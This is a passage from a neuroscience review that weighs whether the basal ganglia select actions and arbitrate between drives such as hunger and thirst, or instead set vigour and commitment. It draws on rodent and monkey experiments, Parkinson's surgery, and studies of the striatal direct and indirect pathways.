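A fixed threshold would arbitrate poorly between drives, because a starving mouse would flee as readily as a full one. Hunger would have to raise the threshold or weaken the threat signal. The basal ganglia could also influence the threshold, since their output neurons inhibit the superior colliculus and, as Coizet and colleagues note, send fibres to the periaqueductal grey. More inhibition would presumably make escape harder to trigger. The midbrain could then determine whether a threat is strong enough to flee from, while the basal ganglia determine whether fleeing takes precedence over feeding. The threshold experiments did not test whether the two regions divide the decision this way.

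### Mice that are both hungry and thirsty

In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023) tested the conflict between hunger and thirst directly. They deprived mice of food and water, held each mouse's head still and put two spouts at equal distances from its mouth, one for water and one for liquid food. They salted the food so that it would do little to relieve thirst. On two-thirds of trials, an odour signalled that the mouse could have a drop from whichever spout it licked first. On the rest, a different odour signalled that it would get nothing. Each session continued until the mouse wanted neither food nor water.

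In 22 sessions, 15 mice chose the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When their two needs were about equal, they repeated their previous choice more than 90% of the time. The lengths of these runs fit a constant 6% chance of switching after each choice, or an average run of about 16 choices. This behavior doesn't fit a fixed ranking of needs, which would lead a mouse to satisfy one need completely before turning to the other. It also doesn't fit a rule in which the stronger need determined each choice, because the mouse would reduce that need until the two were equal and then alternate regularly.

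Thirstier mice were more likely to choose water, but a mouse's previous choice predicted its next one better than its needs did. The researchers estimated thirst and hunger at each moment from how much water and food the mouse went on to take before it stopped, not from measurements of its body.

In seven mice, Richman and colleagues also recorded from many brain regions at once, including the hypothalamus, striatum, midbrain and frontal cortex. In the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know whether food and water were about to become available, about 20% of the neurons already carried information about its next choice. The hypothalamus and midbrain carried more of it than the cortex did. The activity became less informative shortly before the mouse switched, so it was not just a trace of the last reward.

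To explain these results, the researchers described the state of the brain as a ball on a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. Hunger deepens the food hollow and thirst the water hollow. The ball moves according to

velocity = −*a* × slope of the landscape + *b* × random noise

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the choices of the mice. The slope tends to keep the ball in its current hollow, and noise occasionally knocks it into the other one. As the mouse drinks, the water hollow becomes shallower and the ball escapes more easily. If there is too much noise, the animal dithers. If there is too little, it gets stuck on one choice. The model also predicts that a mouse is more likely to switch after a longer wait, and this happened in the experiment.

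Richman and colleagues tested the model by activating neurons in the subfornical organ, a brain structure that detects when body fluids are too concentrated. Ten seconds of this artificial thirst sometimes made hungry mice switch from food to water. After a switch, the mice kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. In a separate test with no spouts or odours, the same stimulation sometimes moved brain activity towards the pattern that precedes drinking, so the shift did not depend on licking or tasting water.

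These results count against a simple contest in which the stronger need wins before the basal ganglia become involved, because extra thirst changed the odds of choosing water but did not determine the choice. However, the results do not rule out a selector. The basal ganglia model with thalamic feedback also tends to continue its current action, and noisy bids might make it produce similar runs and sudden switches. Richman and colleagues did not compare their model with one of that kind.

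They found no region that controlled the switches, and their analysis of the neural activity was inconsistent with an outside signal forcing the switches. But their probes reached only a small part of the brain. Activity from a choice made in one region could also spread so widely that the choice appears to come from everywhere.

Conflicts between hunger and danger may also show persistence. Work by Jikomes and colleagues on AgRP neurons and threat suggested that whichever drive begins first can often prevail (reported in Medical Xpress, 2016). If so, the outcome depends on the order in which drives arise as well as their strength.

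### Loops from the brainstem through the basal ganglia

Supporters of the selector theory reply that the brainstem both sends signals to the basal ganglia and receives their output. McHaffie and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the superior colliculus forms at least three separate loops with the basal ganglia. A signal travels from the colliculus to the thalamus, then to the striatum and the output nuclei, and back to the colliculus. The thalamus comes near the beginning of these loops, but near the end of loops that begin in the cortex.

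*The intralaminar thalamus* (Fisher and Reynolds, 2014) reviews evidence that these loops are fast. A flash of light activates neurons in a rat's striatum after about 115 milliseconds, and injecting an inhibitory drug into part of the thalamus abolishes the response. Turning the eyes towards something takes 150–200 milliseconds, so the striatum can receive the signal before the animal has looked at its source. Some of these thalamic fibres connect more densely to neurons of the direct pathway, which could help an urgent signal from the brainstem take precedence over a slower one from the cortex.

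Coizet and colleagues traced separate routes for approach and escape, mostly in rats. Something in the upper part of a rat's visual field is likely to be a predator, while something in the lower part is more likely to be food or young. Different regions of the colliculus respond to each part of the field.

| | Approach | Escape |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the colliculus | Lateral (lower visual field) | Medial (upper visual field) |
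| Main relay in the thalamus | Parafascicular, rostral intralaminar and ventromedial nuclei | Posterior intralaminar nucleus |
| Part of the striatum | Large areas | The tail, at the back |
| Part of the substantia nigra | Widespread areas of the pars reticulata | Lateral edge of the pars reticulata, and the neighbouring pars lateralis |
| Returns to | Lateral colliculus | Medial colliculus |

We would expect this if approach and escape had separate channels. Coizet and colleagues also cite an experiment in which silencing the tail of the striatum stopped mice from freezing when a dark shape loomed above them. The midbrain was intact, so its circuits alone were not enough to produce this reaction. But the mice did not have to choose between freezing and satisfying another need, so the experiment does not show that the tail helps compare drives.

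In rats, the subthalamic nucleus and the dopamine neurons both receive signals from the approach region of the colliculus and pain signals from the parabrachial nucleus. When Coizet's group silenced the parabrachial nucleus, dopamine neurons responded to pain less or not at all. This convergence could allow either food or pain to interrupt what the animal is doing.

The parabrachial nucleus is also where hunger suppresses lasting pain. If the same neurons send signals to the basal ganglia, hunger would weaken the bid from pain before the basal ganglia compared it with other bids. Coizet and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied how the connections from the parabrachial nucleus and periaqueductal grey to the basal ganglia work when an animal responds to a threat. In their editorial *Subcortical Contribution to the Role of the Basal Ganglia in Action Selection*,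 Coizet and Ambroggi (2024) described the whole subcortical network as long understudied.

### Stopping a meal from the nucleus accumbens

The basal ganglia can also act on the hypothalamus. In 2015 O'Connor and colleagues studied neurons that run from the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, to the lateral hypothalamus. Silencing these neurons prolonged feeding in mice, and activating them stopped it, even in hungry animals. The neurons carry D1 receptors, so this result does not fit the simple rule that activity in D1 neurons releases an action.

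The hypothalamus therefore cannot always resolve conflicts between drives before the basal ganglia have any effect. But the accumbens' ability to stop a meal does not show that it weighs hunger against another need, because it might be relaying another region's decision to stop.

One possible source is the paraventricular thalamus. In *An opioid-gated thalamoaccumbal circuit for the suppression of reward seeking in mice*, Vollmer, Green and colleagues (2022) found neurons connecting it to the accumbens that become less active when a mouse takes sucrose. The circuit can suppress reward seeking. Because the paraventricular thalamus receives fibres from both the parabrachial nucleus and the periaqueductal grey, pain or danger might stop a meal by this route. The wiring alone does not show that this happens.

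### An older selector in the brainstem

Prescott thinks the medial reticular formation may be a second central selector, which would complicate both views. If animals without a forebrain can still switch between basic behaviours, some selection must be possible without the hypothalamus or the basal ganglia.

Humphries, Gurney and Prescott had studied this region's wiring before they proposed in 2007 that it could select actions. They concluded that it is a small-world network, in which most connections are local but any two groups of neurons are only a few steps apart. Such a network would let distant groups influence one another without a direct link between every pair.

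In an intact adult, however, the reticular formation may act only after a drive has prevailed. Gribkova and colleagues describe it as turning actions released by the basal ganglia into commands for posture and movement.

### An experiment that could separate the views

A direct test would be to disrupt basal ganglia output while an animal chooses between food and water. If the basal ganglia arbitrate between drives, the animal's choice should no longer depend on hunger and thirst in the usual way. If other regions have already settled the conflict, the animal should still favour the same need, but act on it too readily, too weakly or not at all.

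Licking alone would be a poor measure because silencing the output nuclei releases movements. Rats treated in this way bite whatever touches their whiskers, and a mouse might lick the nearer spout regardless of whether it needed food or water. The method of Richman and colleagues could avoid this problem because it uses brain activity to predict the mouse's next choice before it moves. An experimenter could silence the output nuclei before the odour arrives and test whether that activity still follows hunger and thirst.

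None of the experiments described above did this. Richman and colleagues recorded from the basal ganglia but manipulated only the thirst neurons. The rats that could not stop biting had no competing needs.

The 2026 preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* comes closer. Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues activated AgRP neurons in mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. Activation alone did not raise the average dopamine level, but it greatly increased the dopamine response to food and reduced the response to cocaine. AgRP neurons have no direct connection to these dopamine neurons. They act through another part of the hypothalamus to reduce the inhibition that the dopamine neurons receive. Small inhibitory currents reached the dopamine neurons about 0.62 times a second, compared with 1.32 in control mice.

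Thirst may also shape dopamine signals. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues found that overlapping groups of dopamine neurons respond to cues for food and water, and that the size of each response depends on the matching need. Information about both needs can therefore reach the basal ganglia, which counts against the idea that they receive information only about the winning drive.

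Bacharach and colleagues then used light to silence dopamine neurons whenever a mouse approached food. The mice ate much less but approached the food just as often. This fits the view that hunger sets the goal outside the basal ganglia, which then help turn it into eating. But the light came on only after the mouse had begun its approach, too late to affect the choice to approach. The mice also didn't have to choose between food and water, and silencing dopamine neurons leaves the rest of the basal ganglia working. A stricter test would offer both food and water to mice that are hungry and thirsty, and disrupt the output nuclei before the mice set off.

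## The view that the basal ganglia set vigour and commitment rather than choice

Another rival to the selector theory holds that the choice of action forms elsewhere, chiefly in the cortex, and that the basal ganglia determine how fast, how forcefully or how soon the animal acts on it. Some supporters emphasise vigour, while others emphasise commitment, the point at which an animal stops weighing its options and settles on one. Results from monkeys reaching for targets support this view. When experimenters silenced one of the output nuclei, the monkeys moved more slowly but still reached for the right targets. Experimenters have not done the same in animals choosing between food and water.

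### What to do and how to do it

Dudman and Krakauer (2016), in *The basal ganglia: from motor commands to the control of vigor*, propose that the mammalian dorsal basal ganglia, which receive input through the caudate nucleus and putamen, mainly set the vigour of movements. In their account, the motor cortex issues the command for a movement, and the basal ganglia adjust its vigour to suit the animal's motivation.

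The symptoms of Parkinson's disease fit this view. Patients tend to move slowly, but Mazzoni and colleagues found in 2007 that they could make fast, accurate movements. Their slowness seemed to come from a bias towards slow movement.

Dudman and Krakauer think that the side branches of motor axons in the striatum carry copies of commands, which the basal ganglia use to adjust a movement while it is under way. Redgrave and colleagues thought that these branches carried bids for selection. Dudman and Krakauer add that the output nuclei have so few neurons, compared with the cortex and striatum, that their signals could contain little detail about a movement, though enough to set its vigour. But the small number of output neurons does not favour vigour over selection, because a selector's output also needs little detail, only enough to indicate which actions to release.

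Dudman and Krakauer's claim leaves room for selection. They do not extend it to the ventral basal ganglia, which they link to the kind of motivation that governs what an animal does. Redgrave and colleagues suggested that drives compete in the limbic region of the striatum, which is largely ventral, so the two accounts could each be right about a different region. Dudman and Krakauer also allow that the basal ganglia might select a well-practised routine as a whole, with its speed already fixed.

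### Guessing where the tokens will go

Thura and Cisek tested the idea of commitment in monkeys in 2017. *The urge to decide and act* (Carland, Thura and Cisek, 2019), a review, describes the experiment. A monkey watched 15 tokens jump one at a time, every 200 milliseconds, from a central circle to one of two targets. It had to reach for the target it guessed would end up with more tokens, and could do so at any time. After the reach, the remaining tokens sped up to one jump every 150 milliseconds in "slow" blocks of trials and every 50 milliseconds in "fast" blocks. An early guess was less reliable but saved time, especially in fast blocks.

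Suppose four of the first five tokens have gone to the right. If each remaining token is equally likely to go either way, the right target has an 83% chance of winning. The monkey can guess now or wait for all 15 tokens. The table assumes that the rest of a trial, including the movement and the pause before the next trial, takes 2 seconds.

| | Chance of reward | Length of trial | Rewards per minute |
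|---|---|---|---|
| Guess after five tokens, slow block | 83% | 4.5 s | 11 |
| Guess after five tokens, fast block | 83% | 3.5 s | 14 |
| Wait for all 15 tokens | 100% | 5 s | 12 |

In this example, the monkey earns more by waiting in slow blocks and by guessing in fast ones.

Thura and Cisek explain such decisions with an urgency signal, which grows while the monkey deliberates and supports both options equally. The monkey commits to a target when

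evidence × urgency ≥ threshold

Suppose the evidence is the chance that the favoured target is correct, minus 0.5, and the monkey commits when evidence times urgency reaches 1. Urgency starts at 1 in slow blocks and 2 in fast blocks, and rises by 1 every second. If the chance stays at 90%, the monkey commits after 1.5 seconds in a slow block and 0.5 seconds in a fast one. If it stays at 75%, the monkey takes 3 and 2 seconds respectively, because weaker evidence is enough only once urgency has risen further.

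The monkeys did settle for weaker evidence as a trial went on, and they decided sooner in fast blocks. Thura, Cos and colleagues (2014), in *Context-Dependent Urgency Influences Speed–Accuracy Trade-Offs in Decision-Making and Movement Execution*, had also used this task to test whether decisions and movements share a mechanism for trading speed against accuracy. The monkeys reached faster in fast blocks and, within a block, faster after late decisions than after early ones. Their eye movements also sped up somewhat in fast blocks, although eye movements had no effect on reward.

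Carland and colleagues propose that one urgency signal controls both how soon an animal commits and how vigorously it moves. A shared signal would make sense for an animal that maximises its rewards over time, because slow decisions and slow movements both delay the next reward.

### What the pallidal neurons tracked

Thura and Cisek recorded from neurons in the external and internal globus pallidus and compared them with neurons in the cortex. Thura, Cabana and colleagues later analysed 736 neurons from two monkeys, many of them from the earlier studies, to find patterns of activity that many neurons shared (*Integrated neural dynamics of sensorimotor decisions and actions*, 2022). One pattern closely followed the evidence for one target over the other until the monkey committed, and others followed urgency.

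| Region | Neurons recorded | Main influences on activity during deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 62 | Evidence |
| Dorsal premotor cortex | 356 | Evidence and urgency |
| Primary motor cortex | 211 | Evidence and urgency |
| External globus pallidus | 51 | Urgency |
| Internal globus pallidus | 56 | Urgency |

In some trials, the early tokens favoured one target and the later tokens favoured the other, and activity in the premotor and motor cortex shifted with them. Many neurons in the globus pallidus instead gradually increased or decreased their firing as time passed. In fast blocks, those that increased often fired more, and those that decreased fired less. The evidence from the tokens had only a weak effect on the external part of the globus pallidus and almost none on the internal part.

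Pallidal activity began to reflect the chosen target only around the moment of commitment, roughly 280 milliseconds before the arm moved. The researchers estimated this moment from the monkeys' usual reaction times in a simpler task, so they could not tell whether the activity began to reflect the choice just before or just after the monkey committed to it.

Carland and colleagues propose the following sequence:

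1. The two reaches compete in the premotor and motor cortex, where evidence favours one or the other.
2. An urgency signal from the basal ganglia gradually amplifies this competition.
3. When one reach has a large enough lead in the cortex, neurons in the internal globus pallidus start to favour it too.
4. Positive feedback between the cortex and the basal ganglia completes the commitment, and the level of urgency at that moment sets the vigour of the reach.

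These recordings are a serious problem for the statistical test that Bogacz and Gurney assigned to the basal ganglia. By their formula, the output for a rightward reach should have fallen from 0.69 to 0.19 as the right target's chance of being correct rose from 50% to 83%, well before the monkey committed. Thura and colleagues found no such change in the internal globus pallidus. They recorded few pallidal neurons, but the contrast with the cortex remained when they limited the analysis to the same small number of neurons from every region.

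Other researchers still think the basal ganglia help weigh evidence. Ging-Jehli describes striatal neurons as accumulating evidence for each option, with the internal globus pallidus controlling how much they affect the decision. Yu (2025) argues that loops through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus can be critical to accumulating evidence. If the striatum accumulates evidence and the internal globus pallidus blocks its effect on the decision until the end, the late pallidal signal would be less surprising. Thura and colleagues did not record from the striatum, so their data cannot rule this out. But the original circuit model has no such late gate, because its output changes gradually with the bids.

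*Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association* describes a different task, in which monkeys learned their goal from a symbol and could choose a movement only after a later cue. Activity reflecting the coming movement again emerged first in the cortex, 30 milliseconds earlier than in the globus pallidus. Activity reflecting the goal showed no such lag. The delay for movements is consistent with a choice made in the cortex, but also with the selector theory, in which cortical signals for different actions have to reach the basal ganglia before they can compete.

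### Slower reaches to the right targets

Dudman and Krakauer rely heavily on experiments that disturbed the internal globus pallidus, because recordings cannot show whether an animal needs the basal ganglia to choose. In the mid-1980s, Horak and Anderson stimulated and damaged it in monkeys trained to make arm movements. This mainly affected the movement itself rather than its initiation. Stimulation had the largest effect late in planning and at the start of the movement. Most changes in pallidal firing also came during the movement, which seems late for a choice.

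Desmurget and Turner published a more direct test in 2010. Monkeys reached for four targets, either in a learned sequence or in random order. When the researchers inactivated the internal globus pallidus, the monkeys reached more slowly but still started their movements normally and followed the learned sequence correctly.

This is good evidence that monkeys can perform familiar reaches in the right order without normal output from that part of the basal ganglia. It is weaker evidence about choice, because each reach had a correct target and the monkeys had practised the task. The slowing is also puzzling if the output nuclei simply hold movements back, since removing their inhibition should make movements easier. To explain it, the vigour account would need a more complicated relationship between pallidal firing and speed.

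Results from the subthalamic nucleus are consistent with the basal ganglia controlling both the vigour and the timing of movement. *Subthalamic nucleus stabilizes movements by reducing neural spike variability* reports an experiment in which three monkeys reached for a lever and pulled it. In some trials they had to move promptly after a signal, and in others they had to wait at least 1.5 seconds and then start by themselves. When the researchers reduced subthalamic activity with a drug that acted on genetically modified neurons, all three monkeys took longer to complete the movement. Two of them also started sooner in the trials that required waiting, and succeeded less often. The reduced activity may have made it harder for them to hold the movement back.

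Speed and force do not fully explain the activity of pallidal neurons. Turner and Anderson (2005), in *Context-Dependent Modulation of Movement-Related Discharge in the Primate Globus Pallidus*, recorded 74 neurons related to arm movements in two monkeys. Even after they controlled for differences in the movements themselves, the activity of 88% of the neurons depended strongly on whether the monkey had to remember where or when to move. The additional information these neurons carry need not be about which action to select.

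By contrast, silencing the other output nucleus, the substantia nigra pars reticulata, leaves animals unable to hold back certain movements, such as biting in rats and eye movements in monkeys. The two nuclei may therefore contribute differently. The substantia nigra connects strongly with the superior colliculus, which can turn the eyes and head without input from the cortex. Reaching in monkeys depends more on the cortex, so losing pallidal inhibition might not be enough to set off an unwanted reach.

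### The details of learned movements

Dhawale and colleagues reported in 2021 that the striatum also controls details of movement beyond vigour. They trained rats to press a lever twice with a set interval between presses. With practice, each rat developed its own elaborate pattern of movements to fill the time. After the researchers destroyed the dorsolateral striatum, the part most closely connected with movement, the rats still pressed the lever but lost their individual patterns and returned to simpler movements that were similar across rats.

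The motor cortex could not have been supplying all these details, since highly trained rats can perform such movements almost unchanged after losing it, as Kawai and colleagues had shown in 2015. Dudman and Krakauer had already suggested that the basal ganglia help to command simple, well-practised movements in rodents, although they thought that mammals with more advanced motor control use the basal ganglia mainly to set vigour.

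The lesioned rats lost a learned movement pattern. Reduced vigour alone cannot account for this, because it would only slow the movement. But the rats still chose to press the lever, so the result does not show that the striatum chose between pressing and doing something else. The striatum could have produced each pattern by selecting a series of small movements in the right order, or by shaping the movement continuously.

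### The paradox of surgery for Parkinson's disease

In 1994 the neurologists David Marsden and José Obeso described a paradox in the surgical treatment of Parkinson's disease. Surgeons sometimes relieve the symptoms by destroying part of the internal globus pallidus. According to the standard account, the loss of dopamine makes the output nuclei too active, so they suppress movements the patient wants to make. Removing some of this inhibition should therefore help.

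Pallidotomy, which destroys part of the basal ganglia's output, does not generally cause unwanted movements. Yet if the basal ganglia block every action except the selected one, the operation should leave some actions permanently unblocked, and patients should make unwanted movements all the time. Pallidotomy even reduces the involuntary movements that drugs for Parkinson's disease can cause, although the standard account attributes those movements to too little pallidal output.

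Surgeons have also destroyed parts of the thalamus that help pass basal ganglia signals to the motor cortex. These operations usually do not make it even harder for patients to move, although they should if those signals were needed to permit movement.

One explanation is that disordered firing does more harm than no firing. The diseased globus pallidus would disrupt movement by sending irregular signals, and destroying part of it would remove that interference. This explains why the operation helps, but it also implies that the rest of the motor system can select ordinary movements fairly well by itself. Supporters of the selector theory already accept part of this. Humphries and Gurney note that damage to the basal ganglia does not prevent movement, and that by the late 1990s many researchers thought the basal ganglia selected movements without initiating them. But supporters have more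 difficulty explaining why unwanted movements do not appear after surgery.

### Partial damage and compensation

Supporters of the selector theory can reply that the surgeon destroys only a small part of the output nuclei. The surgeon targets the region concerned with movement, largely spares the regions connected with motivation and planning, and does not touch the substantia nigra. A patient could therefore lose some control over the details of movement and still arbitrate normally between hunger and thirst. This is a good reason not to draw conclusions about drives from the operation, but it explains less well why patients do not make unwanted movements, because the operation damages the region that should suppress them.

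The brain may also compensate for the damage. *Clinical severity in Parkinson's disease is determined by decline in cortical compensation* suggests that the parietal and premotor cortex make up for some of the lost basal ganglia function. They might do so using healthier parts of the striatum and routes to the muscles that bypass the basal ganglia, although the study could not identify the mechanism directly. Patients have usually had the disease for years before surgery, which gives these changes time to develop. The monkeys with a temporarily inactivated pallidum had no such time, so slow reorganisation cannot explain their accurate reaches, but an existing alternative route could have taken over immediately.

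Mirzazadeh et al. (2025) offer a version of this reply in *A computational model of cortico-basal ganglia circuits for deciding between reaching actions*. In their simulation, the choice emerges from a loop in which cortex and basal ganglia influence each other. Removing one part may do little damage because the others can still settle the competition, but stimulating any part can bias the result. The model reproduces several findings, including that stimulating the internal globus pallidus in favour of one option biases decisions and that inactivating it has little effect when the evidence is strong.

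The model shows that the mixed results are compatible with a shared decision, but its designers built it to reproduce those results. Experimenters could test it by inactivating the internal globus pallidus in a task with weak or evenly balanced evidence, such as the tokens task when neither target has a clear lead. If the basal ganglia contribute to the choice, the monkey's choices should change more when the evidence is weak than when it is strong. If they only control urgency and vigour, the monkey should decide at a different time or move at a different speed, but still favour the target the evidence supports at that moment.

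### Two reaches for the same reward

The monkeys in these experiments did not have to choose between drives. In the tokens task, both targets offered the same reward, and the monkey reached for either with the same arm. Redgrave and colleagues thought that the motor region of the striatum might select a part of the body rather than a particular movement. If so, their theory would not require the basal ganglia to choose between reaching left and reaching right with the same arm.

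The objection that the tokens task involved only similar movements is convincing for the arbitration of drives. A monkey might use its cortex to choose between two targets and still need its basal ganglia to choose between drinking and running away. But the objection also weakens the evidence for the selector theory. Bogacz and Gurney supported their version with tasks in which monkeys judge which of several responses is correct, much as in the tokens task. If the similarity of the movements is a reason to dismiss the pallidal recordings, it is also a reason to dismiss much of the support from those tasks.

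The claim that choices form in the cortex does not easily explain how rats without a cortex can still arbitrate between their basic drives. Supporters of the vigour view would have to attribute these choices to the hypothalamus or brainstem, as the rival view about drives does, or accept that the basal ganglia help to make them.

### Whether commitment is part of selection

Another reply is that deciding when to commit is part of selecting an action, because an animal that slightly favours drinking but never stops deliberating has not selected anything. Redgrave and colleagues required a selector to switch cleanly and completely between actions, and the positive feedback that Carland and colleagues describe could help it do so.

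Urgency can also change which action an animal takes, even though it supports every option equally. If the early tokens favour the left target and the later ones favour the right, a monkey with high urgency may commit to the left before the evidence changes, while one with low urgency waits and goes right. Similarly, when drives compete, a hungry animal that commits quickly might start eating, whereas a slower one might notice a predator first.

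The reply therefore works if "selection" means the whole process that leads to an action, but it doesn't defend the stronger claim that the basal ganglia compare the bids and determine which is largest. An urgency signal need not distinguish hunger from thirst, so it could not by itself make a thirsty animal drink rather than eat. Experiments that stimulate particular pathways in the striatum are more relevant to the stronger claim. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways*, for example, reports that such stimulation can change which option a mouse chooses.

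### A go signal for actions proposed by the cortex

An intermediate proposal is that the cortex selects an action and the basal ganglia control whether and when it is released. Recent evidence from mice supports the part about timing. The 2026 conference abstract *A cortico-basal ganglia circuit withholds impulsive actions to enable prolonged evidence evaluation* describes an experiment in which mice watched a moving pattern for between 3 and 15.5 seconds and licked when they noticed a lasting change in its speed. Silencing neurons with light showed that withholding premature licks depended on part of the motor cortex, part of the striatum and the substantia nigra neurons that this part of the striatum contacts. The researchers describe the circuit as a brake that the cortex controls while the brain accumulates evidence separately. The mice had only one response to make, so the experiment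 does not show how the brain chooses between responses.

Arakawa (2024), in *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*, turned the proposal into a small computer program. One part, representing the cortex, proposed one of two actions in response to a cue. The other, representing the basal ganglia, received the cue and the proposed action, then either released or blocked the action. It learned from reward, with a penalty for releasing the wrong action. Without the penalty, learning failed because nothing discouraged it from releasing every action. The program shows that this division of labour can work, but because Arakawa did not simulate the individual nuclei, it does not show that the brain's circuit produces it.

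The program also shows that timing is hard to separate from choice. Its cortical part began with random proposals and learned to predict the actions that the basal ganglia part released. The basal ganglia part thus taught the cortical part what to propose, although it only released or rejected proposals itself. A go signal could influence the choice between drives in the same way. If the basal ganglia of a thirsty animal kept rejecting proposals to eat, its cortex might eventually propose drinking instead.

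## What recording and stimulating the striatum shows

If the basal ganglia contain a selector, bids for control would enter it mainly through the striatum, so striatal activity should help distinguish between the rival theories. Genetic methods now let researchers record or stimulate D1 neurons, which begin the direct pathway, separately from D2 neurons, which begin the indirect pathway. Most of this work is on mice.

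### What each theory predicts

In the simplest theory, the direct pathway starts movement and the indirect pathway stops it. Wang, McClure and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and indirect pathways of the basal ganglia*, illustrate this with a person walking down a street, whose D1 neurons fire more at the first step and whose D2 neurons fire more when the person stops. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways* contrasts this with a newer theory in which the direct pathway selects the wanted action while the indirect pathway inhibits its competitors. If the basal ganglia instead set the vigour of movement, striatal activity should depend more on how fast the animal moves than on which action it performs.

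| | Go and stop signals | Support for one action, suppression of rivals | Speed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 neurons | Active during movement | Active for the chosen action | Activity changes with speed |
| D2 neurons | Active at rest | Active during movement, to hold back rivals | Activity changes with speed |
| Two different actions at the same speed | No clear prediction | Different groups of neurons | Similar activity |
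| Stimulation during a choice | Starts or stops movement | Changes which action wins | Changes speed or timing |

### Stimulating one pathway at a time

Kravitz, Freeze and colleagues (2010), in *Regulation of parkinsonian motor behaviors by optogenetic control of basal ganglia circuitry*, made D1 neurons sensitive to light in some mice and D2 neurons in others. They shone light into the dorsomedial striatum on both sides of the brain for 20 to 40 seconds at a time while the mice moved freely.

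| | Stimulating D1 neurons (9 mice) | Stimulating D2 neurons (8 mice) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting to walk | More often | Less often |
| Length of each walk | Longer | Shorter |
| Walking speed | Unchanged | Slower |
| Freezing | Less often and for less time | More often and for longer |
| Gait | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Among neurons that responded in the substantia nigra pars reticulata, an output nucleus, stimulating D1 neurons cut firing to about 9% of its usual rate and stimulating D2 neurons raised it to about 162%, as the standard account predicts. *Control of basal ganglia output by direct and indirect pathway projection neurons* (2013) reports more mixed responses, with stimulation of either pathway exciting some output neurons and inhibiting others. But D1 stimulation was better at starting movement when the neurons it inhibited were inhibited more strongly, which supports the idea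 of an inhibitory gate.

Kravitz and colleagues also destroyed nearly all the dopamine fibres in the dorsomedial striatum of ten mice. The mice moved slowly and often froze, but stimulating their D1 neurons restored movement to its level before the damage.

These results fit the idea of go and stop signals, but they do not rule out the other theories. The light activated many neurons at once, including some that might normally support competing actions. D1 stimulation made mice walk more often but not faster, which would be unexpected if D1 neurons signalled only speed, although the mice's smaller movements became more vigorous. Kravitz and colleagues thought the basal ganglia might turn changes in motivation into suitable levels of movement, an idea that falls between selection and vigour.

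### Both pathways active at once

Forcing neurons to fire together shows what effects they can have, but not how they normally behave. Cui, Jun and colleagues (2013), in *Concurrent Activation of Striatal Direct and Indirect Pathways During Action Initiation*, recorded direct- and indirect-pathway neurons in mice that pressed levers for a reward. They used fibre photometry, which meant giving the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium rises inside an active cell, and collecting the light through an optical fibre.

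Both D1 and D2 neurons were more active when the mice were pressing levers and checking for food than when the mice were inactive. Activity in both types also rose before a movement. In the left hemisphere, a rise predicted that the mouse would turn right within half a second, whether it was leaving a lever for the food tray or going back to press again. That part of the experiment used only three mice for D1 neurons and four for D2 neurons.

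D2 neurons were quiet at rest, when they should have been most active if they simply stopped movement. The go and stop theory therefore does not accurately describe normal activity.

The suppression of competing actions explains the result more naturally. A mouse that turns right is also not turning left, rearing or grooming, though some inputs may favor those actions. D1 neurons for the right turn would release it while D2 neurons for the other actions suppressed them, so both pathways would be active at once. During rest there would be less competition and so less activity in both pathways. Cui and colleagues point out that the same theory can explain the freezing that Kravitz's group saw, because stimulating D2 neurons indiscriminately would block the intended action as well as the competing ones.

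Experiments that interrupt a learned sequence fit this account too. Tecuapetla, Jin and colleagues, in *Complementary Contributions of Striatal Projection Pathways to Action Initiation and Execution* (2016), found that mice needed both pathways to start a sequence smoothly. Either inhibiting or overactivating the indirect pathway made the mice abandon a sequence under way. If the pathway only sent a stop signal, that would explain the effect of overactivation but not of inhibition. If its D2 neurons hold back rival actions, inhibiting them could let another action break in, and overactivating them could block the sequence itself.

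However, both pathways might be active because they share cortical input. *The functional logic of corticostriatal connections*, a 2016 review, notes that a single cortical fibre can contact both D1 and D2 neurons. Both types would then respond to the same candidate action, and the balance between them would reflect the factors for and against it. On this reading, the D2 neurons that are active during a right turn represent the factors against turning right and are unrelated to turning left.

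The timing of activity within a sequence also fits poorly with the idea that D2 neurons suppress rival actions. *Segregation of D1 and D2 dopamine receptors* describes mice that learned to press a lever four times in quick succession. Some neurons of both types were active at the start or end of the sequence. Between those points, some D1 neurons stayed active, while some D2 neurons were less active than usual. If D2 neurons suppress rivals, they should be needed for the whole sequence, unless rivals compete mainly at the start.

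Fibre photometry adds up light from many cells, so Cui and colleagues could not tell which action each neuron supported. *Fiber photometry in striatum reflects primarily nonsomatic changes in calcium* later found that the signal comes mostly from outside the cell bodies and does not track spiking. The case against go and stop signals still holds because researchers using microscopes have since seen individual neurons of both types become active together.

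### Different patterns for different actions

In *The Spatiotemporal Organization of the Striatum Encodes Action Space*, Klaus, Martins and colleagues (2017) watched individual striatal neurons through a tiny lens while mice moved at their own pace. Each kind of action had its own pattern of active neurons in both pathways. The action could be identified from the pattern regardless of how fast the mouse was moving, which is evidence against the neurons signaling only speed. More similar actions had more similar patterns. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Basal Ganglia, a Map of Movement* (2017), very different actions shared hardly any active neurons.

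In *The Striatum Organizes 3D Behavior via Moment-to-Moment Action Selection*, Markowitz, Gillis and colleagues (2018) studied shorter pieces of behaviour. They filmed mice with a depth camera and used a program to divide the movement into recurring units called syllables, such as a rear, a pause or a turn. The mice regularly used 41 syllables, which typically lasted about a third of a second each.

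They recorded from the dorsolateral striatum, using photometry to measure both pathways in the same mouse and miniature microscopes to measure individual neurons. Averaged over each syllable, activity in the two pathways rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.76. Within a syllable, it often diverged. During part of a running syllable, for example, activity was high in the direct pathway and low in the indirect one. Using 300 neurons of each type, a computer could identify the current syllable 24% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, and it was most accurate when it used both types.

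Striatal activity during the same syllable was also higher after an unusual predecessor than after a common one, even when Markowitz and colleagues accounted for differences in speed. The activity therefore reflected more than the movement itself.

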